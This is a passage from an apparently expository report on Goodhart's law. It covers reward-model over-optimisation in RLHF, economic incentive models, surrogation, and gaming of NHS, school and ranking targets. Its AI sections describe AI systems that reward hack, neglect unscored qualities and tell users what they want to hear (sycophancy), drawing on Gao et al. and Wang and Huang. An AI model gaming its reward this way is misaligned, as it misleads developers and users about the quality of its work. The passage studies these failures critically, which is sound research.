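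Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline, and larger language models did not make over-optimisation worse. Gao and colleagues link α to regressional effects and attribute β mostly to extremal ones, because independent normal error would reduce the gain but never reverse it. They did not expect their results to cover adversarial effects, since the models of the time were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The gold model stood in for people, so the experiments could not detect any difference between its preferences and theirs.

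### What later work changed

The same general rise and fall appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than either exact formula. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter. If those conditions hold and the true reward rises at first, a developer can stop at the first real decline without missing a higher peak later.

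Gao and colleagues had also predicted that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model in k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final score, at least up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) confirmed that over-optimisation shrinks over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated it.

The 2022 experiments left the role of the amount of data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

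√min(log C, K)

C is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log C, further optimisation has no more information to exploit and risks doing harm. The experiments used reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak performance was predicted to depend on √(log C), and this relationship explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Multiplying the data by 500 raised √(log C) by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the square root is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Like those of Gao and colleagues, the experiments used a reward model in place of people.

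The cause of the decline is still partly unknown. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors have heavy tails, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely moving from its starting point and without getting any better. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, would not prevent this. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n sampling avoids this severe failure if extreme rewards are rarer than under a power law. But when Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They therefore suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues saw came from dependence between error and quality. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the tails of the reward models used in 2022, which could have been different.

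### Checking the highest scores

An ordinary accuracy test mostly measures cases that strict selection rarely chooses. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, there is a 47% chance that its score is in the top 1% of the scores the chatbot normally gets. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the highest-scoring answers are better than average. If they are not, the developer chooses from fewer answers and tests the new limit on separate data. The check uses only the order of the scores, so it also works for ordinal ratings.

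The new check was applied to 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four top-scoring answers were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, choosing the top-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one reduced the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. Limiting the number of answers to choose from raised accuracy by about nine points in those six combinations, but by less than one point across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the risky combinations about as well, so the check's main advantage is that it also indicates how many answers to choose from.

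Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that the strong law is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a fixed limit on optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a mathematical model, where limited optimisation of an imperfect proxy helps and very strong optimisation is catastrophic. Failures were rare among the 65 combinations, which is evidence against treating the strong law as the default at everyday levels of selection. It is much weaker evidence about extreme optimisation, because the test stopped at 32 answers and a heavy tail may have no visible effect until the sample is far larger.

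The tasks in that test also had answers that a computer could check. For the clinic, doctors would have to read a sample of top-scoring drafts alongside some random ones, without seeing the scores. If they prefer the random drafts, the clinic should choose from fewer drafts. But if the doctors share the judge model's weakness for long, fluent replies, they will approve the same bad drafts as the model.

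## How rewards shift effort towards what is measured

If the clinic starts to pay nurses for high scores, instead of only selecting among drafts, nurses will change how they write. Their replies may get better or may only score better. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) describes a common version of this problem, in which customers can rate only what they notice right away, so ratings might lead staff to put visible friendliness ahead of technical quality. A patient who presses the button marked "helpful" can tell whether a reply was kind, but usually not whether it was medically right.

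### Paying for one task out of two

The standard economic model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides effort among several tasks, and that effort is a burden. The employer benefits from all of the tasks but can measure only some, often with error. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Because the worker dislikes risk, the employer must offer higher average pay when the bonus depends partly on luck.

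Suppose the clinic can measure the accuracy of a nurse's replies but not their kindness. As long as the nurse puts some effort into both, the best bonus for accuracy is:

Bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on accuracy and on kindness, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of effort becomes more tiring as the nurse does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one kind becomes as the nurse does more of the other. The nurse's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. In the table, B₁, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1, so a bonus of 1 pays the nurse the full value of extra accuracy.

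| Relation between the two kinds of effort | Best bonus, perfect measure | Best bonus, noisy measure (rσ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5, B₂ = 1) | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Independent (C₁₂ = 0, B₂ = 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| They compete (C₁₂ = 0.5, B₂ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| They compete, and kindness is worth twice as much (C₁₂ = 0.5, B₂ = 2) | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row the clinic should pay no bonus even though it can measure accuracy perfectly, because the bonus would draw too much effort away from kindness. In the top row it should pay more than accuracy is worth, because the bonus also produces kinder replies.

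Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine an extreme case, in which the worker cares only about the total effort a job takes, not how it is divided between tasks. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder neglects these completely. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and on fixed pay will divide it as the homeowner wishes. The builder would respond to any bonus for punctuality, however small, by putting all the effort into punctuality. Fixed pay is therefore best, even for a builder who does not mind risk. This result depends on the builder's indifference to how effort is divided, so it would not hold for a nurse who cares about patients and would not give up kindness for a penny a reply.

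Holmstrom and Milgrom's model may explain why employers use bonuses less than simpler theories predict. They point to fast-food chains, where managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, which balances the temptation to chase this month's sales. The pattern fits the theory, but the people who buy franchises may also differ from those who take salaried jobs.

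Another remedy in the model is to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong bonuses, and the rest in another. The clinic could separate appointment booking from counselling in this way, but it could not assign the accuracy and kindness of a single reply to different jobs.

### Effort on the wrong cases

A measure can also direct effort to the wrong cases. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that reward something other than the employer's objective. These contracts generally fall short of the ideal even when the worker does not mind risk, and the size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

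For a simple illustration, suppose half the clinic's messages are urgent and nurses can tell which. A unit of extra effort is worth 3 to a patient with an urgent message and 1 to anyone else. Effort costs the nurse half its square. Let v be the value of a unit of effort on a given message and p the number of points it adds to the score. With the best possible bonus, the clinic and its nurses achieve this share of the maximum net benefit:

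Share = (average of v × p)² ÷ (average of v² × average of p²)

| Points per unit of effort (urgent, routine) | Best bonus per point | Share of the maximum net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2, 2 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 1, 3 | 0.6 | 36% |

To find out which row it is in, the clinic needs to know whether the effort that raises a reply's score also makes the reply better. It cannot learn this by checking whether last year's high-scoring replies were good.

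### A version for AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They treat an AI system as if it divided a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, only some of which affect its score. The share of the system's motivation that comes from the score is called λ. The rest comes from the developer's actual goals, which training has partly instilled.

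Suppose two qualities matter equally, each is the square root of the effort spent on it, total effort is 1, and only the first quality is scored, with a reward weight of 1. The system then chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise:

√e₁ + (1 − λ) × √e₂

| Share of motivation from the score (λ) | Effort on the scored quality | Effort on the unscored quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
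| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |

When the score supplies half the motivation, total value falls by only 5% but the unscored quality falls by 37%, which a developer who looked only at total value could easily miss. Wang and Huang call this reward hacking, but it is closer to neglect than to gaming, because effort on the scored quality really does improve it.

They also propose an index for predicting which qualities a system will favour. The index is λ × r/w + (1 − λ) for a scored quality, where r is the quality's weight in the score and w is its true importance, and 1 − λ for an unscored one. They use the index to explain *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. If human raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, the reward will give too much weight to user satisfaction.

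According to Wang and Huang, a quality receives too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. The example above contradicts this, because the scored quality has an index of exactly 1 but receives 0.8 of the effort instead of 0.5. A quality receives too much effort when its index is high compared with those of the other qualities, so developers should not treat 1 as a safe value.

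### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang conclude that some distortion is inevitable for any optimised system under any finite evaluation. This is stronger than their model supports.

Total effort is fixed in the model, so a reward can only move effort from one quality to another. The smaller the reward weight, the better the result, and with a weight of zero the effort would split equally again. In practice, organisations often reward a score because they want more effort, and developers because they want a more capable system. If the reward raised total effort from 1 to 1.11, total value in the middle row would return to 1.41. In the bottom row, total effort would have to reach 1.67 for the same recovery. Kindness, the unscored quality, would not recover until total effort reached 2.5, even in the middle row. Below that level, whether the reward has helped depends on how much a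 gain in accuracy makes up for a loss of kindness.

The model also assumes that the qualities are separable, meaning that effort on one does nothing for another. Wang and Huang accept that spillovers would weaken the distortion, but say that it persists as long as some unscored quality is imperfectly correlated with the scored ones. This isn't always true. Suppose an hour spent on accuracy also counts as half an hour spent on kindness, because someone who has read the patient's record can respond to that patient's worries. With the same square-root formula, putting all the effort into accuracy gives a total value of 1.71, compared with 1.57 for an equal split. Putting everything into accuracy is the best possible allocation here, and a system rewarded only for accuracy would choose it.

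The distortion in Wang and Huang's example arises because the score ignores one quality, not because it has too few dimensions. They argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But if the score were the sum of both qualities, it would still be one number, and the system would divide its effort ideally. A finite number of dimensions is therefore not enough to prove their theorem, though their practical warning is sound because real evaluators probably always ignore or misjudge something.

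The same issue affects Wang and Huang's prediction about AI agents that use tools such as web search or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 19 qualities and 100 tools at least 1,090. If evaluators checked one quality per tool, their coverage would fall from 53% to 9%. Wang and Huang suggest testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring qualities that the evaluation leaves out. But counting qualities gives trivial and dangerous interactions equal weight, and a single check of whether a finished program works can detect faults in many interactions.

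### When a rule elicits improvement

Spillovers are also central to *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018), which examines when an evaluator who sees only the results of people's effort can get them to improve instead of gaming the measure.

In their main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. Studying raises both marks, whereas cheating raises only the test mark and copying answers raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating or copying raises a single mark faster than studying does, but matching an hour of studying on both marks would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If marks rise at these constant rates, the teacher can therefore get the student to spend all the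 available time studying by making the test count for between a third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counted for 80%, an hour of cheating would add 2.4 points to the grade, and an hour of studying only 2.

The general condition for this example is:

(test points from studying ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1

With the numbers above, the sum is 4/3. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, the sum would be 2/3, and 40 minutes of cheating and copying would raise the marks as much as an hour of studying. No rule that rewards higher marks could then get the student to study at all.

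Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule of this kind can elicit the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. The amount of effort people have available and how quickly its returns diminish may change the right weights, but they don't change whether such weights exist. A teacher whose students find cheating too easy therefore needs to make cheating harder or find another measure, because a more elaborate formula will not help. For the clinic, a useful second measure might be whether patients can later say what they should do. Reading the record carefully would improve both this measure and the accuracy score, while pasting in a list of symptoms might improve only the accuracy score.

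The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how effort affects each measure and that people respond perfectly to the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who may not fully understand the rule or the effects of their own effort. A nurse who wrongly believes that long replies score well may write long replies even if the clinic sets the weights carefully.

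A reward may also change what workers believe about their employer. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, describe conditions in which paying for quantity raises quality as well. They attribute this to workers who do not know how closely the employer can check quality and take payment by the piece as a sign that the employer can check it well. The effect probably would not last if workers found that nobody was checking.

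### Mistaking the measure for the goal

In these models, a reward changes what people do but not what they care about. A nurse who pastes in twelve symptoms for a bonus knows the patient needs only two listed, and would presumably stop if the bonus ended. But the nurse might come to believe that listing symptoms is good care. Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for this change, in which managers lose sight of the goal behind a measure and act as though the measure were the goal.

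Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation* and tested the idea in two experiments. Surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Choi and colleagues explain this by *attribute substitution*, in which people replace a hard question, such as whether customers are satisfied, with an easier one, such as what the survey score is.

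This confusion is difficult to separate from self-interest, because someone paid for a score has a reason to pursue it either way. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a water treatment plant and choose among nine ways of cutting costs, which could harm water quality. People who received a fifth of the savings chose option 6.98 on average, compared with 4.56 for people on fixed pay. Akinyele interprets the difference as surrogation, but people who understood the risk to the water could have made the same choices for the money.

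A chess experiment by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley, described in Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, separates the two better. Experienced players saw the board and the *material count* for each game, then bet on who would win. The material count is a simple measure based on which pieces each side has left. It ignores where the pieces stand, which can matter just as much. Bentley compared bets on games where one side was ahead in material with bets on games where one side had an equally strong advantage in position. Larger bets on the first kind would show a bias towards the measure.

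The players first bet for themselves, then for a boss who would divide a bonus among them, and finally for themselves again. The boss saw the material count but not the board or the final result. All the players wrote explanations of their bets, but only some knew that the boss would read them. Among the others, the bias towards material grew when the boss arrived and remained after the boss left, although it no longer served any purpose. Players whose explanations reached the boss kept betting much as before.

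The persistence is evidence of more than calculated gaming, but it could come from habit or from a changed belief. Bentley also found a larger effect among people with a strong preference for consistency, which suggests that some players adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had been doing. In either case, an employer may not be able to undo the damage by returning to fixed pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder goes back to following the homeowner's wishes as soon as the bonus disappears, but a nurse who has learned to equate good care with a high score may keep pursuing the score.

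*Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, so pay may not be necessary. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* found that managers who helped to select a strategy surrogated less, but taking part in discussions without making the choice did not have the same effect. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that more flexible measurement systems also reduced surrogation, but only when business conditions were changing quickly and the investment decisions had opportunity costs.

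MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* objects that blaming metrics for such failures is like blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The comparison is weak, because a speedometer does not make people drink, whereas the chess players' judgement changed when a boss began to evaluate them by a measure. Managers are still responsible for the measures they choose. Surrogation is not universal, though. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes two case studies in the medical devices industry in which managers tried to reconcile targets for cost, quality and service while keeping the higher goals in mind.

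### Value capture

*Value Capture*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a broader change. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and begins to make decisions by the simplified version instead. For example, a person may buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about steps. Unlike a manager who surrogates, this person may know that steps are not the same as health and still walk on a sprained ankle to add more of them.

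Nguyen's main objection is that institutions design such measures for their own needs. A measure used for thousands of people must leave out most of what is particular to each. A nurse who adopts the clinic's score as a personal standard therefore gives up the chance to work out what good care means for their own patients. People always take some of their values from others and can usually adapt them to their own lives, but a number that somebody else defines is harder to adapt.

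The argument seems strong for people who never chose the measure and cannot easily leave the institution. It is weaker where a simple target helps people start something, as a step count may for a person who has never exercised. The values a measure encourages can also be better than the ones they replace. A nurse who was proud of being blunt might get better at the job by starting to care about patients' ratings. To call this capture, a critic has to show that the new value is poorer than the old one. An experiment like Bentley's could test whether people keep pursuing a number after it stops mattering, but it could not settle which of their values was better.

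## Gaming of targets in hospitals, schools and rankings

People in public services have sometimes raised a figure by falsifying it, whereas the chess players in Bentley's experiment drifted towards a measure without falsifying anything. Some of the best evidence comes from England, where from 2001 to 2005 the government gave National Health Service organisations, known as trusts, a yearly rating of zero to three stars, based mainly on a few key targets. Newspapers published the results, and six of the twelve hospital trusts with no stars in the first year lost their chief executives.

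### Five things that people alter

Institutions can game a target by changing the record, the timing, the people counted, the effort or the standard itself. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes examples of all five from English health care.

| What people alter | Example |
|---|---|
| The record | Ambulance trusts changed response times of just over eight minutes to less than eight |
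| The timing | Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which officials measured emergency waits |
| The people counted | Nine trusts wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records |
| The effort | A hospital cancelled and delayed follow-up eye appointments, which no target covered, to see new patients on time |
| The standard | A hospital put trolleys in hallways and classed them as beds, to meet a limit on waits for a bed |

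Rewriting a response time is the most obviously dishonest of these practices, but accurate figures can hide worse harm. The hospital that delayed follow-up eye appointments did see its new patients on time. According to its incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the delays, and this is probably an underestimate.

It can be hard to tell whether a change in who is counted is gaming. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) describes a scheme that determined a quarter of British family doctors' income. Each quality indicator was the number of patients for whom a practice met the standard, divided by the number it declared suitable. A practice that met the standard for 70 of 100 patients could raise its ratio from 70% to 78% by declaring ten of the other 30 unsuitable. This would be good medicine if the treatment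 would harm those ten and gaming if it would help them, but the ratio would be 78% either way.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood also classify gaming by how targets encourage it, using three terms from research on Soviet planning. A *ratchet effect* occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's result. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs then have a reason to beat the target only slightly, even if they could do much better. A *threshold effect* comes from a fixed target, which puts pressure on organisations below it but lets those above it slip back towards it. *Output distortion* means meeting a target at the expense of important things that nobody measures. The multitask model of pay also predicts this distortion.

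It is difficult to avoid both threshold effects and ratchet effects. Targets based on each organisation's past results reduce threshold effects but strengthen ratchet effects, while a single national target does the opposite. In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) drew on documents and interviews with senior British officials and found signs of all three kinds of gaming under the Blair government's targets.

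### One ambulance target in four countries

All four countries of the United Kingdom set a target for ambulances to reach 75% of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Only England tied the target to published star ratings, starting in 2002. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time got no stars.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares how many of England's 31 ambulance trusts (32 in the first year) met each standard, as shown in the table. Categories B and C cover less urgent calls. The longer limit was 14 minutes for urban trusts and 19 for rural ones.

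| Standard | Role in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of categories B and C within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of categories B and C within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reported performance improved most on the eight-minute key target and hardly changed on the standard that earned no stars. It got worse on the minor target, especially once the ratings no longer included it. One would expect this pattern if trusts were directing their effort towards the ratings.

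England as a whole reached 75% of category A calls in time from 2003. Wales had set the same target for the end of 2001 but never met it. The Welsh authorities responded by lowering it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those targets too. Scotland reached fewer than 60% of calls in time from 2004, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06.

Wales is the fairest comparison, because Scotland and Northern Ireland had set later deadlines. Lack of money probably doesn't explain its results, since Welsh auditors found that the service spent more per head than rural English services and performed worse. But the auditors also blamed inflexible shifts, old vehicles and weak management, so the star ratings may not account for the whole gap. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary of Bevan's research, adds that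 Scotland later caught up with England on waiting and response times after making services more accountable for their targets. This strengthens the case that consequences for missing targets matter.

The English system combined public embarrassment with the threat of dismissal, and nobody has separated their effects. Bevan and Hamblin think embarrassment is crucial, partly because of an experiment in Wisconsin. Researchers there published a ranking of 24 hospitals by quality of care, gave managers at a second group of hospitals a private report, and gave a third group no report. The hospitals in the public ranking made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups, even though patients did not move from low-rated hospitals to high-rated ones.

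### Response times that stopped at eight minutes

The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate where Hamblin did part of the analysis, examined how often English trusts recorded each response time. The counts should fall fairly smoothly as times get longer, but some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. For trusts with a clear break, the analysts fitted a line to the counts between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict the number of calls between eight and nine. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval.

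Around a third of trusts had "corrected" times in this way. One trust showed a different pattern, with a spike at every whole minute, because staff rounded times by hand. The Commission estimated that corrections had raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real.

This conclusion is reasonable for altered response times, but the test would miss other methods of gaming. Suppose a trust reaches 700 of 1,000 category A calls (70%) in time. If staff later move 67 of the late calls into category B, the trust reaches 700 of 933 (75%), and the distribution need not show a break at eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that trusts placed in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, so they had plenty of room to reclassify calls. Staff at many trusts alleged that this happened,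 though inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. Trusts also started the clock at different points in a call.

Another allegation was that trusts moved ambulances from the countryside to towns. Suppose a trust receives 800 urgent calls from a town and 200 from villages, and reaches 70% of the town calls and 50% of the village calls in time, or 66% overall. If it moves vehicles and then reaches 85% in the town and 35% in the villages, the total rises to exactly 75%. More patients get a fast response, but villagers are worse off. Bevan and Hamblin describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and equity, so whether it counts as gaming depends on what the target was meant to achieve.

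The government justified the target by claiming it could save up to 1,800 lives a year among heart attack patients under 75. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that crews reached within 14 minutes, 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching them within eight or five minutes would have raised survival to between 8% and 10%. Survival therefore falls gradually as response times lengthen, with no sudden drop at eight minutes. The ratings did not include survival, so the English figures cannot show how many lives the faster responses saved.

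### Four explanations for the same result

Bevan and Hood argue that a government cannot tell from the reported figures whether a target has worked. If an ambulance trust reports 76%, there are at least four possibilities:

1. The service is good in every respect, including those that nobody measures.
2. It reaches urgent calls quickly by neglecting other patients.
3. It meets the target in a way that defeats the purpose, e.g. by sending a fast car without a defibrillator.
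4. It missed the target and changed the data.

To judge which is likely, officials would need to know how many managers are honest. Bevan and Hood describe four types of manager. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" do not hide theirs. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but game the targets when they can, while "rational maniacs" reject the goals and falsify data to hide what they do. The mix can also change, because honest managers may start gaming if they see gamers rewarded.

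Other evidence can help show whether improvements in the figures that organisations report about themselves are genuine. Hospital records for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember or count from a different moment, but a gap of 19 percentage points is hard to dismiss. Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the dramatic improvement in English health care was genuine. Economists have since come closer to an answer by using detailed patient records and data on deaths.

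### Shorter waits for planned operations

In 2000 some English patients were still waiting 18 months for a planned operation. The government reduced the maximum permitted wait in steps, to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had a similar health service but no comparable sanctions, so researchers could use a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England and assumes that the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel.

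Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, estimated that the "targets and terror" policy cut the proportion of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six months by about 20%, and the proportion who had waited more than a year by close to 60%. The results varied between published and unpublished data, but every source showed a reduction.

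A hospital could shorten its reported waits by removing people from the waiting list. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) therefore looked at patients who were eventually treated, and found their average wait had fallen by 13 days. The number of planned operations rose, with no apparent fall in emergency care. Hospitals did not seem to change the order in which they treated patients to meet the targets, and some measures of quality improved. The paper also found that hospitals had suspended some patients from the list and removed others, though without apparent harm to their health.

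Critics had feared that shorter waits would mean worse care for other patients. These results are good evidence against a large effect of that kind, but they can't rule out harm to anything the researchers didn't measure, such as the follow-up eye appointments. Spending may also have risen faster in England than in Scotland, although comparisons between hospitals within England supported the main finding.

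### Deaths under the four-hour emergency target

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours, later relaxed to 95%. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013.

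They had no systematic data from before the target and no region without it, so they used the large spike in departures just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving before three hours and after six hours and 40 minutes, then used it to estimate how many would have left at each point in between without the target. Comparing this estimate with the actual departures showed how many patients left before four hours rather than after because of the target.

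A simple comparison of death rates would mislead, because patients who need longer in the department tend to be sicker. For patients who left between three and four hours, Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated:

Effect = actual death rate − (ρ × D₁ + (1 − ρ) × D₂)

Here ρ is the share of these patients who would have left in that hour anyway, and D₁ is their expected death rate without the target. D₂ is the expected death rate for those who left earlier because of the target. The same calculation works for admissions and costs.

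| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department, all affected patients | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Time in the department, patients moved to before four hours | 59 minutes shorter |
| Chance of admission to hospital | 4.6 percentage points higher (12%) |
| Total cost over 30 days | About 5% higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points lower (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | About 3% lower |

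Many of the extra admissions were probably gaming, a way to end the measured wait, since they led to no significant increase in the length of hospital stays or the number of procedures. But deaths still fell, which Gruber and colleagues attribute to shorter waits. The target shortened waits and reduced deaths most for the most serious diagnoses, although it did not raise admissions more for these than for others. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but prevented about as many deaths. On the cautious assumption that the benefit lasted only a year, each year of life saved cost about $43,000.

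The estimate depends on the patients moved forward being typical of everyone who would have stayed past four hours. If doctors hurried the healthier ones and kept the sickest for longer, the method would overstate the number of lives the target saved. Gruber and colleagues checked patients' age, sex, past illnesses and arrival by ambulance. The patients moved forward had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low. However, these characteristics explained only 6% of the variation in deaths, and doctors can see much more about a patient at the bedside.

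False records are less of a worry, because a check on the final digits of the times suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them. Some hospitals had earlier kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting the target. These estimates would miss any harm from that, because the clock started only when a patient entered the department. The study also holds staffing and technology constant, so it measures the effect of the deadline rather than of the whole policy. It is still strong evidence that a target can save lives while people are gaming it.

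### Changed answers in Chicago

A teacher whose pupils' marks affect the school's future can change the answer sheets after the test. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for such cheating in Chicago's public schools by combining two signs. The first is an unexpected fluctuation in a class's scores, such as a large gain one year that disappears the next. The second is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers to hard questions.

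A large gain may have an innocent cause, such as a good teacher, and so may identical wrong answers, if the pupils learned the same mistake. The two signs are much less likely to occur together by chance. If each appeared in 5% of honest classrooms and the two were unrelated, both would appear in only one honest classroom in 400.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher, because some forms of cheating, such as giving pupils extra time, may leave no unusual pattern of answers. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Jacob and Levitt warn particularly about *bright-line rules*, where a fixed cut-off has large consequences.

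Jacob and Levitt later tested the method by having some classes sit another test under close supervision. Scores fell in the classrooms the method had flagged. They concluded that it distinguished cheating from outstanding teaching, where the gains were real. The method was better validated than the English ambulance analysis, since nobody could repeat an emergency call to check how long the ambulance took.

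### Law schools and the World Bank

Rankings create a different problem, because one institution can rise only if another falls. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used interviews to study how American law schools responded to the annual ranking in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high admission-test scores. Some put weaker applicants on part-time courses, which the ranking excluded from its average test score. Others gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate.

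The first response changes the school's effort, the second changes which people are counted, and the third changes what counts as a job. Espeland and Sauder also describe a self-fulfilling effect, in which small differences in rank influence applicants, donors and the academics whose opinions feed into later rankings, so that nearly equal schools can become unequal. Interviews are good evidence of how this happens but not of how many schools did it.

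The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments set targets for their rank. In 2012, for example, Russia's president ordered a rise from 120th to 20th place by 2018. Much of the index concerned formal rules for a standard hypothetical firm in a country's largest city, so a government could raise its rank by changing those rules without helping most businesses.

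The World Bank discontinued its Doing Business index in September 2021 after a scandal inside the Bank. A review had found irregular changes to the data for four countries. Without them, China would have ranked 85th instead of 78th in the 2018 edition, and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th in the 2020 edition. An outside law firm reported that senior managers had pressed staff to improve China's position, but the Bank's chief executive at the time disputed this finding.

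Its successor, *Business Ready*, covered 50 economies in its first edition in 2024 and about 100 in its second, and the Bank planned to extend it to most of the world in 2026. It combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, and it scores regulations, public services and efficiency in practice separately. A government can still try to raise one of these scores, but it has no overall rank to advertise or defend.

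### Where gaming is most likely

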